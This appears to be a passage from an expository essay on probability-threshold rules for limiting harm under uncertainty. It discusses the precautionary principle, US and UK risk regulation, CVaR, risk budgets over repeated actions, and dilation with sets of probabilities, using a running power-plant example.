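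Huemer would give harm a large but finite weight and multiply that weight by the harm's probability, so a large enough benefit can always outweigh the harm. Some philosophers still defend absolute constraints. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that critics have conflated several types of non-consequentialist theory, and uses formal results to distinguish them.

The argument is strongest against people who believe that a harm outweighs every benefit. A regulator can adopt a limit for other reasons, for example because she doesn't trust the operator's figures for the benefits. She may then accept the inconsistent verdicts on the two plants in order to have a rule that inspectors can apply to one plant at a time, though perhaps not if there were two thousand plants.

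### Precautionary principles as choice rules

Philosophers have similarly disputed whether the precautionary principle can serve as a rule for choosing between policies. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that it cannot, because it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. He tried to find a claim so weak that every supporter of the principle would accept it. The claim is that if two acts each have a non-negligible chance of leading to equally bad catastrophes, and one is *sufficiently* more likely to do so, the other is preferable.

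Peterson proved that no set of preferences meets this requirement together with three others. The first is that preferences must form a consistent ranking. The second is that an act that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens must not rank below it. The third is that some increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe must be exactly balanced by better prospects of an ordinary good.

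*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) explains how the conflict arises. Suppose "sufficiently" means by at least one percentage point, and three policies have catastrophe probabilities of 2%, 2.6% and 3.2%. Each increase is too small to trigger the principle, so a large enough benefit can make the second policy at least as good as the first, and the third at least as good as the second. The third must then be at least as good as the first. But its catastrophe probability is 1.2 points higher, so it is worse than the first under the principle.

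In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) rejects Peterson's premises. He argues that Peterson's theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, but people often invoke the principle without knowing them all, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. He also objects to the balancing condition because it allows ordinary benefits to make up for catastrophes. The principle singles out catastrophes because ordinary benefits cannot make up for them, so it is no surprise that adding this condition leads to a contradiction.

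His other objection is that Peterson's version of the principle compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a repair team can use either of two methods to fix a leaking nuclear plant. To put figures on it, suppose one method kills the team in one situation with a probability of 10%, and the other kills it in eight situations with a probability of 5% each. The second method is four times as dangerous, but Peterson's version selects it because 5% is lower than 10%. The threshold rule avoids this problem because the probability of the harm event includes every way the harm could happen.

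Stefánsson replies that the eight situations have the same outcomes under each method and so should count as one, which removes the problem. He also needs Peterson's version to hold only where a single catastrophe is possible, since a general principle with a false implication is itself false. He then replaces the exact balance with a weaker condition, that a benefit can make up for at least some increase in catastrophic risk, and the conflict remains. Supporters can still avoid it by denying that any benefit can make up for such an increase, but Stefánsson finds that too implausible to take seriously and notes that many defenders of the principle also reject it.

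He then considers a version closer to the threshold rule, in which one act is preferable to another if the other's likelihood of catastrophe is above a fixed threshold and its own is not. This version can rank policies consistently, but it has Huemer's problem with combinations. Suppose a regulator's limit is an upper cancer risk of 10 in a million, and each of 20 pesticides has an upper risk of 8 in a million, so she approves them one at a time. If all the upper figures could be true together, somebody exposed to all 20 has an upper risk of about 160 in a million.

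Stefánsson stresses that this can happen even if the chemicals don't interact. To be sure of staying within an overall limit, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical she will ever be asked to approve, which he says isn't feasible. Expected costs don't cause this difficulty because they add up. If each chemical's benefit exceeds its expected cost and the chemicals don't interact, their total benefit exceeds their total expected cost.

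*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) shows that Peterson's conclusion holds even without assuming that a person can rank all options and compare the likelihoods of all events. Stewart starts from a version of the principle on which, if two acts are equally likely to lead to a catastrophe, neither rules out the other. He adds the condition that an act becomes strictly preferable if it makes a better outcome more likely at the expense of a worse one. These two requirements are inconsistent, because two acts may carry the same risk of catastrophe while one has better prospects otherwise.

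The threshold rule avoids this last conflict because it lets the operator choose whichever permitted action has the better prospects. Stefánsson's result about combinations still affects it, since all 20 pesticides pass if the regulator judges them separately, whatever rule she then uses to choose among the permitted actions.

### Air pollution law in the United States

The US Clean Air Act once required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". This requirement was hard to apply to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, because it causes cancer and scientists knew of no risk-free level of exposure.

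EPA feared that banning all emissions would close an entire industry, so in 1976 it required plants to cut emissions as far as the best available technology allowed. It had estimated that without controls, the plants would cause up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living near them, and it expected the standard to cut emissions by 95%. But EPA did not say whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the law barred EPA from considering cost and required zero emissions.

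The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). EPA's lawyer had conceded that the agency's approach would let it set a limit of 99 parts per million for a pollutant known to cause harm at 100, if a lower limit cost too much. The court thought this put feasibility in place of health. But it found no sign that Congress had wanted to ban every pollutant without a known safe level.

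The D.C. Circuit instead required two steps. EPA must first decide what level of emissions is "safe", looking only at the risk to health. A safe level can carry some risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe, but if no level above zero carries an acceptable risk, the limit must be zero. EPA may then set a stricter limit to provide the ample margin of safety. It may consider cost and technology when deciding whether to tighten a safe limit, but it may not use them to justify an unsafe one.

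The first of these steps is a permission rule, and the second weighs the benefits of the options it permits. However, the court handled uncertainty differently from the threshold rule. It noted that drawing a straight line from the effects of high doses down to zero shows some risk at every level because of arithmetic, not knowledge. It allowed EPA to deal with such doubts mainly through the margin, where cost also counts. The threshold rule includes these doubts in the credal set, so it can forbid an action because of them before anyone considers cost.

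The court left the acceptable level to EPA. According to Travis (1988), benzene was the first cancer-causing chemical that EPA regulated under the Act after this decision, and the agency initially proposed four values for an acceptable risk. In its final rule of 1989, EPA treated a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as presumptively acceptable. It then aimed to limit the risk to about 1 in a million for as many people as possible, taking cost and feasibility into account. EPA also used these two figures as the ends of its risk range for Superfund sites.

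Congress changed the order in 1990. Large sources of pollution must now meet technology-based standards first, and EPA then reviews the remaining risk, still using the 1989 approach.

### Three regions of risk in the United Kingdom

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also combines a limit with weighing. HSE (1988) first published this approach for nuclear power stations, after an inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to other industries.

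The framework divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out activities in the *unacceptable* region whatever their benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the *tolerable* region, people put up with a risk to get benefits such as jobs or electricity, and the operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the *broadly acceptable* region are so small that HSE does not usually ask for further precautions, although operators must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

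| Boundary | Who or what it covers | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above | death of a member of the public exposed to the risk "in the wider interest of society" | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unacceptable above | one accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | death of a worker or member of the public | 1 in a million |

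The duty in the middle region corrects the leniency of a simple limit. Suppose the plant's operator could halve the chance of an accident at low pressure by fitting a sensor. The upper probability would fall from 0.8% to 0.4%, a reduction worth up to 20 if an accident costs 5,000. The threshold rule does not require the sensor, because low pressure already passes. Under HSE's approach, she would have to fit it unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. She would clearly have to fit a sensor costing 5 and would not have to fit one costing 2,000. She would probably have to fit one costing 25, because the balance deliberately favours safety.

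HSE says the upper region is based on equity and the lower two mainly on utility. The limit protects each person from excessive risk, however much others gain. Below it, the regulator compares costs with reductions in risk. The limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people partly answers Huemer's example of the ten cities, since it can forbid an activity that imposes only a small risk on each individual.

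The upper limits have less effect than their place in the framework suggests. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that they "rarely bite", because they were designed for the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. Most of the control of risk therefore comes from good practice and the duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable.

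HSE has also set a stricter tolerance where people give up less by meeting it. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the risk of death would be above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making existing sites safer.

The figures are still in use. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances, takes its limits on individual risk from the 2001 document and tells inspectors to require reductions in intolerable risks "almost irrespective of cost". The tolerability of risk is also central to the framework of ONR, the nuclear regulator.

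HSE calls its limits guidelines and allows exceptions when there are exceptional reasons. Under the American law, the President could exempt a source of pollution if the necessary technology was not available and national security required the source to operate. Officials in both countries could therefore take a large enough benefit into account, but they had to make an open exception instead of adjusting the estimate of harm.

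### Severity

Even a regulator who cares only about harm may object that the threshold rule ignores how severe the harm is. If the harm event is defined as "an accident", the rule does not distinguish a broken window from a destroyed town.

The simplest remedy is to define several harm events, each with its own limit. The regulator might allow 1% for any accident, 0.1% for one that kills somebody and 0.001% for one that kills 50 or more. An action must meet every limit. HSE's separate limit on accidents with 50 or more deaths is an example. Severity still makes no difference within each class, so an accident with 50 deaths counts the same as one with 5,000 unless the regulator adds another limit.

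Another remedy is to limit the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. With ε at 1%, this is the average loss over the worst 1% of the probability. For a loss L, the formula is

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L) \;=\; \min_{\beta}\left\{\, \beta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\beta,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

Here β is a trial threshold separating ordinary losses from bad ones. The second term adds the average excess above that threshold, and the sum is smallest when the probability of a loss above the threshold is ε.

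At low pressure and a fault probability of 20%, the probability of an accident is 0.8%, so accidents make up four-fifths of the worst 1% of cases. If an accident costs 5,000, the CVaR is 4,000, and if it costs 500, the CVaR is 400. The upper probability of harm is 0.8% in both cases. The CVaR therefore reflects how bad an accident is, but the regulator again needs a figure for that.

If the average loss in the worst 1% of cases (the CVaR) is within some limit, the loss exceeds that limit at most 1% of the time. A cap on CVaR is therefore at least as strict as a 1% cap on the probability of exceeding the same limit, and usually stricter. For the cable with a normally distributed load, the cap on CVaR requires a rating of about 553 kg, compared with 547 kg for the cap on the probability of overload.

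Steve Zymler, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that this difference can disappear when the planner knows only the mean and covariance. Let 𝒫 contain every distribution with the known values, and let L be the amount by which some quantity exceeds its limit, so that harm means L > 0. Then

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}} P(L>0)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \operatorname{CVaR}_\varepsilon^{P}(L)\le 0$$

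provided that L is a continuous function of the uncertain quantities and is either concave or quadratic. A concave function grows at a constant or slowing rate, and a quadratic one may include squares, as the energy of a moving object does.

The cable shows why. Suppose the worst fraction ε of loads averages *d* above the mean. To keep the overall mean the same, the other loads must average ε*d*/(1 − ε) below it. The variance is smallest if every load in each group equals that group's average, so

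$$s^2 \;\ge\; \varepsilon d^2 + (1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\varepsilon d}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,d^2$$

and *d* can be at most √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations. This is the same margin that the robust limit on the probability required. At a tolerance of 1%, both limits need a cable rated for 699 kg. The distribution that makes an overload most likely puts all the bad loads exactly at the limit, so their average is at the limit too.

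A planner in this position who limits only the probability of an overload therefore also controls the size of overloads, without any further restriction. But this result depends on the set of distributions and on the loss. It does not apply to the plant, where the operator has a range of fault probabilities instead of a mean and covariance, and where the loss jumps from 0 to 5,000. The result also measures severity by the size of the overload in kilograms. If any overload drops the load on a crowd, the severity depends on the crowd, and the theorem does not apply.

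### When waiting is also dangerous

If the harm event includes the 3% risk from the old boilers that customers start when the plant is idle, a limit of 1% forbids waiting. The rule still permits running the plant at low pressure, which has an upper probability of harm of 0.8%, provided this supplies enough heat to keep the boilers off.

If low pressure is not available, no option passes. The upper probability of harm is 3% for waiting, 2% for normal pressure and 10% for full pressure. The operator must still do one of these, so she needs another way to choose.

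She could limit how much an action increases the probability of harm compared with waiting. The 2026 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues does this with log-odds. If the boilers have a risk of exactly 3%, normal pressure lowers the probability of harm by at least one percentage point at every fault probability, so it passes. Full pressure can raise the probability by seven points, so it fails a limit of one point. Waiting always passes because it is the baseline.

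The result is less clear if the boilers' risk is also uncertain. Suppose it is anywhere from 0.1% to 3%, whatever the state of the valve. Normal pressure could then be 1.9 percentage points more dangerous than waiting, if the valve is bad and the boilers' risk is at its lowest, so the rule forbids normal pressure. If the operator treats normal pressure as the baseline, because the plant has always run that way, waiting could be 2.8 points more dangerous, so the rule forbids waiting. The rule permits only the option she calls the baseline, so a relative limit needs a reason for the choice of baseline, such as a duty not to make the neighbours worse off than they would be without the plant.

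The operator could choose the option with the lowest upper probability of harm, which is normal pressure at 2%. This rule needs no baseline and always gives an answer when the list of options is finite. But it ignores benefits. If full pressure had an upper probability of 2.1% and earned a hundred times as much, she would still have to choose normal pressure. Some shields avoid this by also permitting options whose upper probability is within a fixed margin of the lowest.

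The method can also fail to distinguish between options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake that might be saved by adding iron acetate. One group of scientists thinks the chemical will save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die regardless. If the harm event is the lake's death and each opinion counts as plausible, the upper probability of harm is 100% with or without the chemical. Comparing the two options shows an advantage to adding the chemical, because it prevents the lake's death if the first group is right and doesn't make it more likely if either of the others is. However, the chemical would also harm animals that drink from the lake. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice because the worst outcome of adding the chemical is both a dead lake and harmed animals.

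Raising the tolerance ε to 2% permits normal pressure, and raising it to 3% permits waiting as well. If the operator raises it only until something passes, she again ends up choosing the action with the lowest upper probability of harm. If the regulator raises it permanently, the operator may run at normal pressure even on days when the boilers are off and waiting is perfectly safe. A temporary exception avoids this, but somebody must check that the safer options are unavailable, because an operator who wants to run at normal pressure has a reason to let the low-pressure equipment break down.

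## Repeated actions and new information

A regulator who sets a tolerance for each run of the plant does not limit how many runs the operator may make. What the operator learns between runs can change whether the next one is permitted.

### A hundred runs with one valve

At low pressure, the upper probability of an accident is 0.8%, so the threshold rule permits a run at a tolerance of 1%. If the operator makes 100 such runs, the probability of at least one accident is at most 80%, however the runs are connected, because it can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for each run (the union bound). If she treats the runs as independent, the maximum is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

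Both figures are too high, because all the runs use the same valve. A sound valve never causes an accident, however often she runs the plant. A faulty one causes at least one accident in 100 runs with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98.3%. The upper probability of at least one accident is therefore

$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.96^{100}) \approx 0.197$$

| Runs at low pressure | Union bound | Treating runs as independent | All runs sharing one valve |
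|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 80% | 55% | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 20% |

The figures for independent runs would be correct if the operator fitted a new valve before every run and each valve had its own 20% chance of a fault.

Even 19.7% is almost twenty times the tolerance, yet the rule permits every run. Updating on the plant's record doesn't change this. Each run without an accident is evidence that the valve is sound, and after 20 such runs Bayes' rule lowers the top of the operator's range from 20% to just under 10%. The rule then permits normal pressure as well.

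The regulator could instead limit the probability of at least one accident over all 100 runs. But if the probability of a fault is 20%, the probability of at least one accident is also about 20% at both low and full pressure, because a faulty valve is almost certain to cause an accident within 100 runs at either pressure. If the plant restarts with the same valve after each accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.8 at low pressure and 10 at full pressure. Over a long period, a limit on the probability of at least one accident therefore ignores most of the difference between the two pressures.

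### Two skiers and a marksman

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued against probability limits in ethics on the grounds that risks add up. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman believes he ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but must never kill an innocent person. He doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

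Suppose he may shoot only if the probability that he will kill an innocent person is at most 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Then he ought to shoot the first skier, and he ought to shoot the second. But if he shoots both, the probability that he will kill at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so he ought not to shoot both. Jackson and Smith found this kind of dilemma especially implausible and rejected the limit.

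The threshold rule permits actions but never requires them, so it doesn't produce quite the same contradiction. Someone with one parking permit may use either of two spaces, but not both. Once the driver has taken one space, though, the permit no longer covers the other, whereas the threshold rule permits the hundredth run regardless of the other 99.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* that the limit can be defended if it is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier could object if the probability that he is innocent were above the limit, but it is 4%, which is within the limit. Nobody bears the combined risk of 7.8%, so nobody can object to it, and the marksman may shoot both.

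Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, objects that one person can bear several of the risks. Suppose a patient needs three treatments, each with a 4% chance of harming her. Each is below a limit of 5%, but together they have an 11.5% chance of harming her at least once. The plant's neighbours are in the same position, because they live beside it for all 100 runs. The reply by Aboodi and colleagues would better suit a company that ran 100 plants once each in different towns, since each town would face a risk of only 0.8%.

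Lee-Stronach also criticises Patrick Hawley's proposal to first eliminate every option that is too likely to break the prohibition, and then choose among the rest. This would eliminate shooting both skiers. But suppose a doctor has to treat 30 patients with either of two drugs, and each patient has a 90% chance of benefiting from drug A and being harmed by drug B, and a 10% chance of the reverse. Even if the doctor gives everyone drug A, the probability that nobody is harmed is only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Every plan is more than 95% likely to harm somebody, so even a 95% limit on a whole plan's probability of harm rules out giving everyone drug A, which is the best choice for each patient.

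Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, answer the critics with ordinary expected utility instead of a limit. They defend the view that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. In the model from Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 units, and the total value of curing headaches approaches 10 but never reaches it. A 1% chance of saving a life is worth 0.1. Curing ten thousand headaches is worth about 5, so it is the better choice, even though no number of headaches outweighs a life. The model has no probability limit, so two actions cannot together exceed one.

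However, the question of how to count actions arises again if a donor who has paid to cure ten thousand headaches then receives the same amount of money a second time. If she judges her new choice on its own, curing headaches is again worth about 5. If she adds the new cures to the earlier ones, they are worth only about 0.001, and she should take the 1% chance of saving a life. Lee-Stronach says that his reply with Lazar therefore needs a principled account of whether to judge single actions or sequences. He tentatively suggests judging actions together when they decide between competing claims of the same people, which would also mean judging the plant's runs together.

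In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) defends judging each choice separately. He argues that people who believe in strict prohibitions already refuse to trade one violation against another. They would not tell a lie now even to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later. On his view, a combination of choices has no risk limit of its own, so the marksman may shoot both skiers if each shot is permissible on its own.

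Jackson and Smith had anticipated part of this answer with the case of a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney says that the marksman still makes two choices, because he could also shoot either skier alone. But if his only options are to shoot both with one bullet or to shoot neither, he makes a single choice with a risk of 7.8%, which is above the limit. So he may shoot both only if he could have shot them separately. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive.

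At the plant, it would mean that the operator may start 100 low-pressure runs one at a time, but may not start a machine that carries out the same 100 runs and has no off switch. The neighbours face a 19.7% risk in both cases. Starting each run separately does let her stop if she discovers a fault, but this matters only if she inspects the valve or gets some other warning.

### Dividing a risk budget

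Engineers deal with accumulation by setting a limit for a whole period and dividing it among the steps. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published a method for this in 2008, called iterative risk allocation, for planning the paths of vehicles. If the whole path may fail with probability at most Δ, the planner gives each step *t* its own limit ε*ₜ* and requires

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T \;\le\; \Delta$$

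By the union bound, a plan that meets every step's limit also meets the limit for the whole path, even if the risks are dependent.

Some steps gain much more from extra risk than others, so the planner can do better than giving every step the same share. In Ono and Williams's example, a racing driver saves more time by cutting close to the wall at a corner than by driving near it on a straight. Their method starts with some division of the risk budget and finds the best plan for it. It then moves risk from steps that don't need their full share to steps where the limit constrains the plan, and plans again, repeating this until the plan stops improving.

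Suppose the regulator gives the plant a budget of 10% for a season of 100 days. Dividing it equally allows 0.1% a day, which rules out even low pressure. If the operator divides it unequally, the union bound allows 12 days at low pressure (bringing in 120), five days at normal pressure (150), or one day at full pressure (100). The best use of the budget is therefore five runs at normal pressure, each of which a 1% limit per run would forbid. But the budget forbids a thirteenth run at low pressure, which the limit per run would permit. A regulator who wants both kinds of protection has to impose both limits.

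The union bound leaves some of the budget unused because it doesn't account for the shared valve. With the exact formula, the operator could run at low pressure on 16 days instead of 12, but this assumes the runs have no other source of danger. If they do, the union bound still holds as long as the figure for each run is correct.

The regulator has to choose the period a budget covers, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. If the plant gets a new 10% budget every year and a new doubtful valve each January, the probability of an accident over ten years can reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A yearly budget also gives the operator a reason to use up whatever is left in December. The regulator could instead set one budget for the plant's whole life, but then an operator who used it up early would have to shut down a plant that was no more dangerous than before.

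The regulator also has to decide whose actions count. If each company has a budget, its owners can get a second budget by splitting the company in two. If each neighbour has a budget, the size of the company makes no difference, but somebody has to add up the risks from every plant, road and factory nearby. HSE settles these questions by convention, with yearly limits for individuals, although its limit for workers does not cover every danger in a worker's life. Under any budget, the regulator may also treat two identical actions differently because of what came before them, an objection Huemer raised about jurors.

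### Limiting policies or acts

A policy is a plan, fixed in advance, for what the operator will do in each situation, and it can include lotteries. Suppose her policy is to repeat the earlier lottery each morning, with a 40% chance of normal pressure and a 60% chance of waiting. The policy meets a 1% limit because, before each draw, the upper probability of an accident is 0.8%. But whenever the draw selects normal pressure, the same limit applied to individual acts forbids the run.

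This prohibition is hard to defend to someone who lives beside the plant all season, because it gives up benefit without making them any safer. Each day's lottery is exactly as dangerous as a run at low pressure and earns more on average. The upper probability of harm over 100 days is 19.7% whether the plant uses the lottery or low pressure every day.

Someone who visits the neighbourhood only on a day when the plant is running may see it differently, since she bears a risk of 2%. An inspector would also find a limit on policies harder to enforce. He can read the pressure gauge, but it doesn't show whether the operator drew lots once or kept drawing until she got the result she wanted. He would need a trustworthy record of the draws.

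Bengio and colleagues' 2024 guardrail tests each proposed action using the latest observations, whereas Mark and Liu's controller may rely on an earlier plan after a disturbance. A limit on policies can therefore let the operator take an action whose probability of harm she now knows is far above the limit.

### When a free inspection makes things worse

Extra information should never hurt a person who maximises expected utility, because she can always ignore it. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), Blau showed that it can hurt a person who must satisfy a chance constraint.

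Suppose the operator knows that the valve's fault probability is exactly 5%, and can only wait or run at normal pressure. The probability of an accident at normal pressure is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, so the rule permits running and she earns 30. Somebody then offers her a free and perfectly accurate inspection. It has a 95% chance of showing that the valve is sound, in which case she will run the plant as before. If it shows a fault, which has a probability of 5%, the probability of an accident rises to 10% and she will have to wait. Her expected benefit falls to 95% of 30, or 28.5, so the inspection appears to be worth −1.5.

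This calculation leaves out accidents. If an accident costs *C*, the two expected utilities are

$$\text{without inspection: } 30 - 0.005\,C \qquad\qquad \text{with inspection: } 28.5$$

and the inspection does harm only if *C* is below 300. At the original cost of 5,000 it raises her expected utility from 5 to 28.5, and at 500 from 27.5 to 28.5. The figure of 300 is also the cost below which it would be worth running the plant with a valve she knew to be faulty. The inspection therefore makes things worse only when it triggers a prohibition that expected utility would not support.

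This may happen even when accidents are expensive. If the neighbours bear most of the cost, the operator's own share may be below 300, which gives her a reason to refuse the inspection. A regulator who applies the limit to what operators know should therefore also require cheap inspections. In the original plant, the operator has a reason to inspect without being told to, because a sound valve would let her run at full pressure and earn 100 instead of the 10 she earns at low pressure.

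Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming, replied in 1975. They attributed the dilemma to Blau's formulation of the problem, not to chance constraints themselves. One formulation avoids the dilemma by applying the original limit to the operator's whole policy, including what she will do after each possible inspection result. If her policy is to run the plant at normal pressure whatever the inspection shows, the probability of an accident is 0.5%, the same as without the inspection. This policy is still within the limit, so the information cannot reduce her benefit. But this solution also permits her to run the plant after she has learned that the valve is faulty and that the probability of an accident is 10%, which few regulators would accept.

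In *Climate targets under uncertainty* (2011), Schmidt and colleagues found the same difficulty in climate policy. Governments may aim to keep the probability of exceeding 2°C of warming below some limit at the lowest possible cost. A fixed limit leads to serious conceptual problems if scientists later learn more about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Schmidt and colleagues say that governments would presumably revise the target, and so need some account of how to choose it. They propose weighing a measure of the risk of crossing the target against other goals.

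### Dilation

Blau's dilemma arises with a single probability distribution, and only one of the two possible results stops the operator. With a credal set, *every* possible result can stop her. This can happen because of dilation, in which the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever a person observes. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when dilation occurs.

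Suppose the only danger at normal pressure is now a hidden crack, which would make an accident certain. The operator knows that the probability of a crack is exactly 0.5%, so the rule permits her to run the plant. She also has a crack detector with a single light. If the wiring is correct, the light comes on when there is a crack. If the wiring is reversed, it comes on when there isn't one. The probability *z* that the wiring is correct is between 10% and 90%, and it doesn't depend on whether there is a crack.

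The light is on if there is a crack and the wiring is correct, or if neither is true. It therefore tells her only whether the two facts agree. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{crack} \mid \text{light on}) \;=\; \frac{0.005\,z}{0.005\,z + 0.995\,(1-z)}$$

This is 4.3% if *z* is 90% and 0.06% if *z* is 10%. If the light is off, the two results swap. Either way, her range widens from exactly 0.5% to between 0.06% and 4.3%, and the rule forbids her to run the plant.

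Under each distribution in the set, the average risk after seeing the lamp is still 0.5%. A lit lamp raises the probability of harm if the wiring is probably correct and lowers it if the wiring is probably reversed, and an unlit lamp does the opposite. The upper probability therefore comes from the first distribution when the lamp is lit and from the second when it is unlit.

In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that dilation conflicts with a Bayesian result, due to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a final decision. According to *Divisive conditioning* (1997), dilation can persist in some models even as the number of observations grows without limit.

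Dilation is less strange than it first looks, because the wider range can correctly describe how little a person knows about what an observation means. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) repeats an example by Walley in which somebody tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is one half. After seeing the first toss, a person who doesn't know how the two are connected can't rule out any probability from 0 to 1 that the second lands heads.

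Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, explore two ways of avoiding dilation: changing how people update their credal sets, and excluding sets that can dilate. At the plant, the operator could follow the first by leaving her range at 0.5% after seeing the light, but she would then need a rule for when to disregard evidence. She could follow the second by settling on a precise probability for the wiring, but she would then be claiming to know something about the detector that she doesn't.

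### Sticking to a plan

Teddy Seidenfeld used cases like this in 2004 to argue against Gamma-maximin. Suppose a run brings in 30 and an accident costs 5,000. Before looking at the detector, the operator values a run at 30 − 25 = 5, so she prefers it to waiting, which is worth 0. After looking, the lowest expected utility of a run is about −186 whether the light is on or off, so she waits. If she foresees this, she would pay up to 5 to leave the detector switched off.

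Under E-admissibility, which Seidenfeld contrasted with Gamma-maximin, both running and waiting remain defensible after either reading, so the operator may continue as planned, though the rule doesn't require it. The threshold rule gives her less freedom. She can't run the plant after looking at the detector, so if she wants to run it she must avoid looking, even if she would lose nothing from an accident.

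Grünwald and Halpern trace the conflict to two different games against an opponent who wants the decision-maker to lose. In the first, the opponent chooses a distribution from the credal set before the evidence appears. The decision-maker's best strategy is then to choose the plan with the best worst case at the start and keep to it. In the second, the opponent chooses after seeing the evidence, so he can use it too. Her best strategy is then to update every distribution and look for the best worst case again. If she plans for the first game and then switches to the strategy for the second, she appears inconsistent because she is using the right strategies for two different games.

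In their simplest example, an agent must predict whether an event with a probability of exactly two-thirds will happen, after seeing a signal that may be related to it in any way. If she plans in advance, she chooses to predict that the event will happen, whatever signal she sees, and is wrong one-third of the time. If she decides after seeing the signal, the event could have any probability as far as she knows, so she tosses a coin and is wrong half the time.

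Most operators don't face such an opponent, and the detector's wiring was the same before the light came on as after. The game with an early choice therefore describes her situation better, and the best plan is to ignore the light. This also follows from Grünwald and Halpern's proof that ignoring a signal is optimal in advance if, for every probability the set allows for the event, some distribution in the set gives the event that probability and makes the signal independent of it. Here the distribution with *z* at 50% meets the condition. But in their version of the Monty Hall problem, the best plan in advance is neither to ignore the evidence nor to update on it in the usual way.

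They also give a condition, called rectangularity, under which planning ahead and updating lead to the same choices for someone who judges actions by their worst expected loss. A set of probability distributions is rectangular if it contains every distribution made by taking the probabilities of the evidence from one member and the probability of harm given each piece of evidence from any member, not necessarily the same one. The operator's set isn't rectangular, because one such combination gives a 4.3% probability of a crack whether the light is on or off, and so 4.3% overall, which contradicts the 0.5% she started with.

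If she added the missing combinations, the rule would already forbid her to run the plant before she looked. In a rectangular set, the upper probability of harm is at least an average of the upper probabilities after each possible observation, so if it would be above the limit after every observation, it must be above the limit beforehand. She would gain consistency by including a distribution she knows is false. Rectangularity also doesn't resolve Blau's dilemma, because the limit itself causes it, even when the set has only one distribution and is therefore rectangular.

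Fixing a plan in advance removes both problems. Evidence can't make the operator worse off, because she can always choose a plan that ignores it. But the plan covers only evidence she thought of beforehand, and she needs some way to hold herself to it. The more serious drawback is that it treats the faulty valve and the ambiguous light alike, permitting her to run the plant after either. She knows after the inspection that an accident has a probability of 10%, whereas after seeing the light she knows only that the probability is between 0.06% and 4.3%.

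The threshold rule can't separate these cases either, because it uses only the upper probability, which is above 1% in both. The lower probability does differ, so the operator could keep to a plan that met the limit when she made it, but stop if new evidence puts even the *lowest* probability of harm above 1%. She would then stop for the faulty valve and carry on after seeing the light. However, this exception gives weak protection when a real warning is hard to interpret. If a strange noise from the valve moved her range to between 0.9% and 50%, she would still be free to run the plant.
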